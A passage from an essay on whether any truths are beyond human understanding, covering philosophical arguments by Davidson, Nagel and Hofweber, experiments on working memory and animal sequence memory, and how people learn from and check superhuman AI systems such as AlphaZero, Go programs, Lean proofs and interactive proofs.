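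Aaronson discusses a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. A program that looked up its replies in this table could pass for a person, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. If we are reluctant to say that the program understands the conversation, one reason may be that understanding involves using a reasonable amount of time and memory. In that case, Deutsch cannot treat speed and memory as minor differences between minds.

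But complexity limits the superhuman mind too. Even with much faster hardware, it could search the lists for only a few dozen more guests than we can. To do much better than us, it would need a better method than checking every list. Good methods exist for many puzzles of this type, though nobody has proved whether any method is always fast. If the superhuman mind found a better method, it might be able to teach it to us.

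A difference in speed alone can also matter. If a superhuman mind performed 10¹⁵ steps a second and a person with a pencil performed one, the person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thought. Deutsch says that by universality he means the kind that does not require impracticably large resources, and a person with a pencil lacks that kind. A person with a good enough computer might have it, but she would still have to understand the computer's output.

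### Davidson on languages we could not translate

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues that we cannot make sense of the idea of a superhuman mind with a language full of true sentences, none of which we could ever translate. Philosophers would say that such a mind has a different conceptual scheme, meaning a different way of dividing up the world. Davidson's argument does not depend on what brains can compute.

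Davidson notes that people who describe foreign schemes usually do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that the Hopi language contained a view of the world too different for English to match, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson also argues that it makes sense to talk of different points of view only if they can be compared within a common framework, and that if they can, they are not so different after all.

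Davidson then asks how we could tell that a creature was speaking at all. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must have quite detailed beliefs and intentions. We could hardly attribute these to a creature unless we could translate what it said. So evidence that we cannot translate some noises may also be evidence that they are not speech.

One might answer that we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, even if we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that statement correctly.

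Davidson's main argument draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate account of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of this statement translates the German sentence into English. Davidson thinks Tarski's requirement gives our best understanding of truth. So he thinks that when someone describes an alien's sentences as true but untranslatable, we do not know what "true" means there.

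Davidson thinks that if we could translate some of the alien's sentences but not others, we still could not identify a different scheme. To interpret anybody, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. When they then say something odd, we can attribute it to a strange concept or a strange opinion, and no evidence requires us to choose one explanation over the other.

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes a speaker to say things. This interpreter has to work as other interpreters do, and so would find that the speaker agrees with it about most things. Since the interpreter is always right, the speaker must be mostly right too. If the argument works, a superhuman mind could not discover that humans are wrong about nearly everything. But it could still know a great deal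 that we could never think of, just as an adult can find that a toddler is mostly right about cups and shoes and still know far more than the toddler does.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They could talk and find things out, but there would be truths they could never grasp. If one of them wondered whether such truths existed, the thought would make sense and be correct, although none of them could give an example. Nagel thinks we can have the same thought about ourselves, because there might be beings as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds.

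Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing because he thinks Nagel has only explained why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp. Davidson departs from this natural view because of what he takes Tarski to have shown about truth, and Nagel never discusses Tarski. Edward compares Nagel's case to an argument against determinism that only explains why people find it natural to believe in free will.

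Even so, Nagel's example is a problem for Davidson. The nine-year-olds could repeat his argument word for word and conclude that nobody could have truths they couldn't express. Davidson could answer that anyone could add our words to their language, which could then express whatever ours can, even if none of its speakers understood the new words. But then the conclusion would not show that the nine-year-olds could understand the truths their language could express.

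Davidson also moves too quickly from what we could recognize to what could exist. Even if we cannot confirm that the Saturnian is translating Plutonian, he may be doing so. Hofweber's incommunicability test makes this clearer, because the being in that test speaks our language perfectly. If it told us that it had thoughts it could not put into English, we would have no special reason to think we had misunderstood that one sentence. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) raises a separate objection, that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes.

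Edward offers a different example, which he thinks Nagel should have used. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign because her opponent can force checkmate in four moves. Both players explain why and demonstrate on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests suggest that the child never will. The explanation uses only ideas the child already has, such as "king" and "move". So people may be able to express a truth in their language and still be unable to understand it. Edward concludes that Davidson can admit that we could never understand some sentences of our language and still consistently hold that it could express every truth.

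This makes Davidson's position easier to defend, but a much weaker answer to the fear that a superhuman mind's reasons would be beyond us. The child's limit is perhaps less severe than Edward suggests. If the losing player has about thirty possible replies at each of three turns, there are about 27,000 lines of play. A very patient child with a notebook could check that every one ends in checkmate. The child would then know that the win was forced, but would not see it as a strong player does.

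### Tools that combine

Boudry and colleagues base their optimism on scaffolding, whose parts can work together. A camera, a telescope, a computer and a theory of light can do far more together than any of them can alone. Twenty tools give over a million possible combinations, and every new tool doubles the number. Boudry and colleagues think nobody can say where our understanding must stop, because nobody knows what tools people will invent.

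In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The pessimists among them observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand the curvature of space-time or the wave functions of quantum mechanics unless their biology changes. The pessimists would have been wrong, because humans came to understand both with little change in their biology.

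This is a good reply to anyone who tries to infer our limits from the environment in which our brains evolved. But the story can only be told about truths that humans went on to grasp. If humans have missed some truths for 40,000 years because they cannot grasp them, an alien who predicted that we would never grasp one of those would have been right so far, and no human could give that example.

Being able to combine ideas endlessly also does not guarantee that we can reach every truth. In Hofweber's example, we can combine integers forever without reaching a fraction. Boudry and colleagues suggest that human thought, with its tools, may resemble a universal computer, while other animals resemble adding machines. If so, the integers are the wrong comparison. But this is a suggestion about the nature of our minds, and it faces the same difficulty as Deutsch's argument about universal machines.

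### Learning to think about quantum mechanics

Boudry and colleagues take quantum mechanics as their test case because it is so far from everyday experience. Before looking at a tossed coin, we can give heads and tails a probability of ½ each. Quantum mechanics usually starts instead from amplitudes, which can be negative or involve the square root of −1. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a certain spot by two routes, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. Either route alone would give a probability of ¼, but together the amplitudes cancel, as ordinary probabilities cannot, so the particle never arrives there.

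Physicists have nevertheless developed some feeling for the theory, largely through comparisons. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a plum pudding with electrons in it, and Ernest Rutherford pictured it as a small solar system. Students learn such a picture, find out where it fails and replace it with a better one. One comparison can also rest on another. The solar system was hard to make sense of until Newton compared an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired horizontally from a mountain.

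Some quantum results seem less strange to someone who knows about ordinary waves. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. Similarly, a short pulse in water has a fairly definite position but no single wavelength. It can also help to replace amplitudes with Wigner functions, which behave much like ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Both versions of the mathematics make the same predictions, but they suggest different ways of thinking about a problem.

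This shows that imaginative understanding can improve with training, though it gives no one a complete picture of the quantum world, and even experts still need the mathematics. Bewilderment at a new theory is therefore a poor guide to how well people will eventually grasp it. Ideas that once seemed absurd have often become easier to understand, so today's strange theories may too, an argument Boudry and colleagues call an "optimistic meta-induction."

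### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who believe in closure. To show that consciousness will always be a mystery, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the mind cannot understand consciousness. He would also have to show that no combination of tools, including those nobody has invented, could bring us any closer to understanding it. But if he knew that much about consciousness, he would already have made progress on the problem. They also cite Daniel Dennett's remark that posing a supposedly unanswerable question starts the kind of inquiry that might answer it.

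We can sometimes prove that a set of tools will never do a certain job. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, including constructions that nobody has tried. But Wantzel knew exactly what his two tools could do, and nobody knows this about human thought, so the demand on McGinn is fair. It is less fair to someone who says only that some truth is probably beyond our grasp, without claiming to know which. Boudry and colleagues mention Uriah Kriegel's version of mysterianism as more consistent than McGinn's, because Kriegel claims not to know why consciousness mystifies us.

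Nobody has proved the optimist's case either. That would require showing that every truth can be reached with some combination of tools. Boudry and colleagues concede that we may never fully represent some areas of reality, and say only that it is too early to call any of them closed.

### Whether a community can understand

Much of this optimism depends on counting a group's knowledge as human understanding. Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues follow here, calls this "distributed comprehension". He thinks we assume that understanding must belong to one person only because we admire the lone genius.

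A group can do many of the things we expect from someone who understands. If an engineer asks a laboratory why its detector gave a strange reading, the laboratory can find the person who knows, and that person can explain it and repair the fault. If a thousand people each check one page of a long proof, and others check that the pages fit together, the group has good reason to believe the theorem, even if nobody has read the whole proof.

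A group can also have representational access, because a theory can be accurate no matter how many people wrote it. But it is much harder to see how a group could have imaginative understanding of something that no member grasps. Perhaps nobody in the group would notice that the proof uses the same trick twice, or see what the theorem suggests about another problem.

If any computer we use counts as part of human understanding, then a superhuman artificial mind would count too, and nothing it understood would be closed to us. The claim that no truth is closed to human minds would then be true but uninteresting. A better test is whether some person can use what the machine produces to think further, as Einstein did with his notes. By this test, a list of a machine's correct answers adds to our knowledge but may add little to our understanding.

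### Hofweber's idealism

Hofweber thinks there are no ineffable facts, although he gives four arguments for them. Whether there are any depends on how we talk about facts. In "Fred said that it was raining", the words "that it was raining" might refer to a thing called a proposition, just as "Fred" refers to a man. If so, propositions exist independently of us, and it would be surprising if our language could express them all. Hofweber calls this view externalism. He prefers internalism, on which the words tell us what Fred said but do not refer to anything.

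An internalist needs to explain why it follows that Fred said *something*. Hofweber points out that the word "something" often does not pick out a thing. If his daughter wants a unicorn, then she wants something, but there is no unicorn that she wants. He thinks we can use words like "something" and "everything" in two ways, either to talk about the things that exist or to generalize over sentences in our own language. "Everything exists" is true on the first use but false on the second, because there it implies that Santa and the Easter Bunny exist.

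If internalism is right, the claim that humans can express every fact generalizes over our own sentences. It amounts to an endless list: we can express that snow is white, we can express that grass is green, and so on. Every item on the list is true, because we express the fact when we say that we can, so the whole claim is true.

Real numbers are not a counterexample to this, because Hofweber allows us names for objects. He answers the comparison with the honeybee by saying that there *could not be* aliens who represent more facts than we can. They might have better spaceships and defeat us easily, but we could represent any fact they could. In his view, if we could not even in principle translate some of their inscriptions, those inscriptions would have no content.

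Hofweber calls this a form of idealism, the family of views on which minds are central to reality. In his view, the range of statements that could be true or false depends on us. He does not think that our minds created electrons, or that we decide which statements about electrons are true. He later defended the view at length in his book *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023).

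The argument can look like a trick, and Hofweber compares it to a man's claim to own everything when by "everything" he means only his own things. Hofweber replies that the man restricts the meaning of the word, whereas the internalist has a different account of what the unrestricted word does. He adds that which account is right is largely an empirical question about language, which he has not settled.

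Nagel's nine-year-olds are a harder test. If their word "everything" also generalizes over their own sentences, they too speak truly when they say they can express every fact, yet we can see that they are missing a great deal. So the truth of the same sentence in our language doesn't tell us whether we are in a similar position. Hofweber could reply that *we* can truly say the children miss some facts, while nobody can truly say this of us in our language. But we wanted to know whether anyone could do better than us, and a being that did might not describe its advantage in our language.

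*Beyond Us*, an essay on realism and the limits of thought, objects to any idealism that guarantees a perfect fit between mind and reality. A realist only needs the idea of a gap between the two to be comprehensible, and the comparison with other animals makes it so. The idealist has to rule the gap out completely, which the essay calls dogmatic. That charge is a little unfair to Hofweber, who offers an argument and says what would refute it. But his argument requires us to accept that facts about words like "that" and "something" could rule out a kind of alien, and one may reasonably be more confident that such aliens are possible than that internalism is correct.

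One can also reject ineffable truths without being an idealist. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that we cannot make sense of truths whose structure human thought could never represent, the kind Hofweber had thought most promising. She believes realism requires us to reject ineffable truths. But she does not conclude that we can grasp everything. She thinks the explanation of why anything exists at all may be something no statement could capture, so even a complete list of truths might omit it. On her view, one could grasp this explanation only through an insight that does not take the form of a thought that something is so.

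### Limits that a greater mind would share

Some limits apply to every mind, so they do not put humans at a special disadvantage. One, which Wolpert set aside, is the limit on predicting whether programs will stop. Suppose a program called *H* could predict this correctly for every program. We could then write another program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. *D* then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Suppose *D* is given its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have predicted that it would run forever, and if *D* runs forever, *H* must have predicted that it would stop. Either way *H* is wrong, so no such program can exist.

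The proof applies to anything that a computer could imitate. If Deutsch is right that a computer could imitate any physical object, the proof applies to every physical mind. A superhuman mind could settle many cases that we cannot, but it could not have a method that settles every case.

Prediction has limits as well. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

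Better measurement extends forecasts of chaotic systems only a little. If errors doubled every day, measuring ten times as accurately would add just over three days to a forecast, and a million times as accurately about twenty. No mind could eliminate the errors, because quantum mechanics does not allow perfectly precise measurements. A superhuman mind might still be better than we are at predicting averages and patterns, which climate scientists can predict even when they cannot predict the weather on a particular day. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

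Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superhuman mind might be unable to say how a particular marriage would have gone if the couple had never moved to another city, even if it knew far more than we do about how such marriages usually go.

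## Experiments on what people can grasp, learn from machines and check

Both sides in the dispute about closure rely on claims about what human minds can do, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested a few of them. Experiments can measure how much a person can think about at once and test whether people can learn what a superhuman machine has learned, but they cannot show that a truth is closed to everyone forever. There are also ways to confirm that a machine is right without following its reasoning.

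### How many variables fit into one thought

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many variables a person can relate to one another at once. This is different from how many items a person can remember, since someone can keep a seven-digit phone number in mind without relating any digit to the others.

The limit is hard to measure because people divide problems into pieces. A baker, for example, treats "cream the butter, sugar and egg together" as one step rather than three ingredients. Halford and colleagues therefore used statistical interactions, where the effect of each variable depends on all the others, so people can't deal with the variables one at a time. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, two variables interact. If the difference between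 carrot and chocolate is larger when the cakes are iced, three variables interact. If that increase depends on whether the cakes are rich or low in fat, four variables interact.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with data of this kind. They saw bar graphs of invented data next to an unfinished description, which they had to complete to match the graphs. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five. To keep harder problems from simply having more to read, the researchers compared one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that had the same total number of bars, and compared four variables with three in the same way.

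Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary of the experiment for general readers, quotes one participant as saying, "I kept losing information." Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that people can handle at once.

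Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the cake problems to 86 college students. Each student answered two questions of each type, with four possible answers per question, so guessing would have produced about 25 percent correct. Their counts give these results:

| Type of problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two interactions of two variables | 92% | 24 seconds |
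| One interaction of three variables | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two interactions of three variables | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One interaction of four variables | 72% | 65 seconds |

Du and Sun did not test five variables. They kept the descriptions and graphs on the screen until the student answered, so nobody had to memorize anything. Problems with more variables were still harder, so having all the information in view evidently does not remove the difficulty.

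Writing down intermediate results helps much more. To measure a five-variable interaction on paper, a person can subtract the 32 bars in pairs, which leaves 16 differences, then subtract those in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 31 subtractions of two numbers each. A patient twelve-year-old could do it, although the academics in the experiment did no better than chance in their heads. So Halford's limit applies to the unaided mind and doesn't limit what people can find out.

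But simplifying a problem this way can hide how its variables relate. *Planning Following Stroke*, a paper on how stroke patients plan, gives the example of speed, which relates distance to time. A driver can read her speed from a dial as a single quantity, which is easier than thinking about distance and time together, but she then loses sight of how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. The paper notes that this loss is temporary, because she can go back to the fuller idea when she needs it. Someone who has done 31 subtractions has the right answer, but if the fuller idea has five variables, she may be unable to go back and think about it all at once. In the terms used earlier, she has representational access with little imaginative understanding.

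Halford himself went further, saying in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it." This confuses understanding something with taking it all in at a glance. Mathematicians describe five-dimensional figures as accurately as they describe the tesseract. The experiment makes it likely that nobody could take in all the relations in such a world at a glance, which is a much smaller handicap than being unable to understand it.

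### Memory for order in other animals

Using writing requires keeping track of order, since "killer whale" and "whale killer" contain the same words but mean different things. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) argue that nonhuman animals remember order only roughly. They collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell one sequence of lights or sounds from another.

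In one of these experiments, pigeons got food for responding to one light followed by another, but not for responding to the reverse order or to either light shown twice. They needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85 percent correct. Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the same task, and the people passed 95 percent within 25 trials. Finches needed 300 to 800 trials per sequence for tasks that people learned in 6 to 8, even when the sequences consisted of syllables from finch song. Animals have less trouble with single signals. Rats can learn to tell two single signals apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to do the same with two sequences.

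Ghirlanda and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people did better because somebody had explained the task to them. The animals had usually had hundreds or thousands of practice trials with the equipment beforehand, which the comparison leaves out. In nearly all the studies, the instructions told people only how to respond, not which sequence was correct. The pigeons' difficulty also depended on the particular sequences. If A and B stand for two stimuli, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA in about 300 trials, but made almost no progress in telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000.

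Ghirlanda and colleagues think that an animal remembers a sequence as a set of fading impressions. While a red light is on, the animal's trace of red climbs towards a maximum of 1, and when the light goes off, the trace sinks towards 0. Suppose, for illustration, that in one second a trace covers half the remaining distance to 1 if its light is on and loses three quarters of its strength if its light is off. Each light lasts one second. The animal then ends up with these traces:

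- Red then green leaves 0.125 of red and 0.5 of green.
- Green then green leaves no red and 0.75 of green.
- Green then red leaves 0.5 of red and 0.125 of green.
- Red then red leaves 0.75 of red and no green.

If we plot each pair of numbers as a point, red–green lies 0.28 from green–green, 0.53 from green–red and 0.80 from red–red. An animal with this kind of memory should therefore find red–green hardest to tell apart from green–green and easiest to tell apart from red–red, and the experiments show the same pattern. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percent.

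Bats process complicated sequences of echoes and songbirds learn songs, but Ghirlanda and colleagues attribute these exceptions to special adaptations that don't extend to arbitrary sequences. Later tests have mostly supported their view. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), five people averaged 79 percent correct after about 22 trials, while bonobos did not remember the sequences with any precision. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) reports similar difficulty in another species.

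Reindl and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*. They report that both humans and chimpanzees tell sequences apart more easily when the order makes causal sense, so poor results with arbitrary lights may underestimate what animals can do. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), two of whom (Lind and Enquist) had proposed the original hypothesis, reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025)* that the new data support it. The hypothesis is compatible with animals having some sensitivity to order, so some success by chimpanzees does not refute it, but its supporters need to specify how much success would refute it.

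If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why the comparison between humans and dogs is misleading. A person who cannot hold five variables in mind can write them down, but a dog with a poor memory for order could not use writing to make up for it, because reading requires that same memory.

Humans might also lack some basic ability needed to use a superhuman mind's tools, a possibility these experiments do not address. The researchers knew to test whether pigeons could remember sequences because they could do so themselves, and they could hardly design a test for an ability they had never thought of. But they can look for things that a machine does well and people do badly, and then test whether people can learn them.

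### Taking concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program made by Google DeepMind, became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess knowledge that people lacked and tried to teach it to some of the world's best players. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

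AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and its search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Inside the network, the position becomes a long list of numbers, with 16,384 at the layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

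To find the weights for an unknown concept, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered and rejected. In a network with only three numbers, these might be 2, 5 and 1 in a position on the chosen line and 2, 1 and 1 in the corresponding position on a rejected line. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would then score the first position 5 and the second 1. The researchers looked for weights that gave the chosen line higher scores at every step. Many lists of weights could do this, so they took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to have zeros almost everywhere. If AlphaZero's plan worked by avoiding something, they looked for weights that gave the chosen line lower scores instead.

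The method would miss any concept that doesn't take this simple additive form. To check that it worked, the researchers applied it to themes that chess players already know. When they pushed the network's numbers in the direction of one of these themes, AlphaZero could solve more puzzles about it.

Schut and colleagues also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves. This still produced many candidates that were familiar or applied to only one position, and they removed most of these with two filters.

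To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. For each concept, they looked for a version that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on positions it had not seen. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain did not come just from seeing good chess. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

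To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players. They measured how well they could reconstruct each concept from the patterns that each set of games produced in the network. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

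A concept that passes is unusual compared with a sample of human games, but a player may still have had the idea without using it in any of those games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players alive. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they first tried four puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new puzzles. They received no verbal explanation of the concepts, and a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

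All four improved, and together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Three had 12 puzzles at each stage, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5. The fourth had 16 puzzles at each stage and improved from 6 to 7.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which invited the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which justified the apparently wasted move. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why the pawn mattered.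 The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at the start, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-stage puzzle but missed its move in a last-stage puzzle on the same concept. The concept involved giving up material for space and leaving the king less protected than most players would like. The grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players followed old habits even when they had learned the idea.

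With so few puzzles, one or two lucky solutions could noticeably change a score, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so the final ones may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to take strange-looking quiet moves seriously when AlphaZero's choice counts as the correct answer. Testing each of them on a concept they had not studied would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. The researchers had made this kind of comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

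Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the result does not show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn, because the researchers had discarded any that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. They also found that the remaining concepts were closely related to familiar ones such as space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters were surprised by when AlphaZero used these ideas and how it combined them, but it did not seem to have a basic idea that they lacked.

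Hofweber's incommunicability test concerns a being that has mastered our language, but AlphaZero has no language. If people in the experiment could learn from it by looking at a few well-chosen examples, then a machine's inability to explain itself is poor evidence that its knowledge is beyond us.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample. In 2016 the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players, and it beat more professionals in 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021.

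The quality of human decisions in Go had stayed fairly level for 66 years, Scientific American reported, and began to rise after AlphaGo defeated top players in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, previously unplayed moves were on average worse than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that they were associated with better decisions afterwards.

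A change after 66 years of level scores is good evidence that the programs made a difference, although Shin and colleagues say only that the programs may have done so. It is harder to know what the players learned. A program scored the moves, so a professional who memorized the openings it rated highly would have scored better without understanding them. The memorized moves would stop helping once an opponent did something unexpected. Improvement in positions that nobody had prepared for would suggest that players had also learned something more general.

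The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a later study of nearly 750,000 moves by professionals. Sukwoong Choi and his co-authors found that players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by a Go program. This connects the improvement more directly to the programs, but much of it could still come from copying.

### Proofs that a computer can check

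Go players had good reason to take the machines' moves seriously, because the machines kept winning. In mathematics, where there is no opponent to beat, a computer can check a proof one step at a time.

A short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), and this is also twice a whole number. To check the proof by computer, someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to apply a permitted rule to something already established. A program then checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them are valid. Because the check is mechanical, it works just as well on a proof with millions of lines as on this one.

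A person who relies on such a check can skip the proof but still has to read the claim. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" in a way that included every odd number, the formal statement would be easy to prove, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid under that definition but would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. So people still have to check that the formal definitions match what they meant.

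### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

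The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the zeta function is never zero at points with real part greater than ½. One manuscript claims to prove this for real parts greater than ⅞. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

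OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs but not all of them. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company accepts that the others may contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs, all from a group without Lean proofs. The panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the results, and independent experts have not had time to confirm most of them.

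Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the manuscripts, dismissed at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow either the proof or the criticism cannot tell which model is right. The Lean versions matter because a Lean proof of the right statement would settle the question without the reader having to trust either model.

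Many mathematicians want more than to know that a theorem is true. The same article describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In September, more than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the October release, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared a statement by a group whose name translates as the Association for Human Mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the group asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

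Their complaint makes sense even if every proof is correct. A mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted a proof can use the theorem, but she cannot take the proof's main idea and try it on another problem.

A few days of confusion over badly written manuscripts is very weak evidence that they contain truths closed to human minds. Somebody edited the paper on the zeta function to make it easier to read, and OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. It would be more interesting if good mathematicians spent ten years on a short, verified proof and still couldn't see why it worked. Even then, they could have stated the theorem and each step of the proof from the beginning, so the fact would not be ineffable. It would be more like the forced checkmate, which a child can verify without seeing it as a strong player does.

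### Twenty correct answers

Lean needs a complete written proof, but a person can sometimes check a claim without seeing one, by asking questions that only someone with the right ability could keep answering correctly. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the following example in the 1980s.

Imagine two networks of friends, each with six people. In network A, the six form a ring, and each person is friends with the two people next to them. In network B, they form two separate trios, and everyone in a trio is friends with the other two. Both networks have six friendships, and everyone has exactly two friends. A superhuman mind claims that the networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the people would turn one into the other.

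To test this, a checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks. She shuffles the six names at random, writes out the list of friendships and asks which network it came from. Suppose that, on the list, Ann, Dev and Eve are all friends with one another, and so are Bo, Cy and Fay. The mind sees two trios and answers B. If the claim is true, the mind can give the right answer every time.

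If the claim were false, some renaming would turn A into B. Shuffling the names of A would then produce each possible list with the same probability as shuffling the names of B. The list would contain no information about the coin, so even an unlimited intelligence could only guess, and it would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Anyone can see the difference between the networks without a test when there are only six people, but 100 people can be renamed in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, too many for the checker to try. Good computer programs can compare most networks of this size by cleverer methods, so the example is useful mainly for showing how the test works. The checker's part stays easy, since she only has to flip a coin, shuffle some names and compare an answer with her notes. The mind's persuasiveness doesn't matter because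 she considers only whether it answers A or B.

Guessing would produce 20 correct answers about one time in a million. This differs from the probability that the networks are the same, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. If the checker initially thought the networks were a thousand times more likely to be the same than different, then after 20 correct answers she should still give a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that they are the same. Another 20 correct answers would reduce that to about one in a billion.

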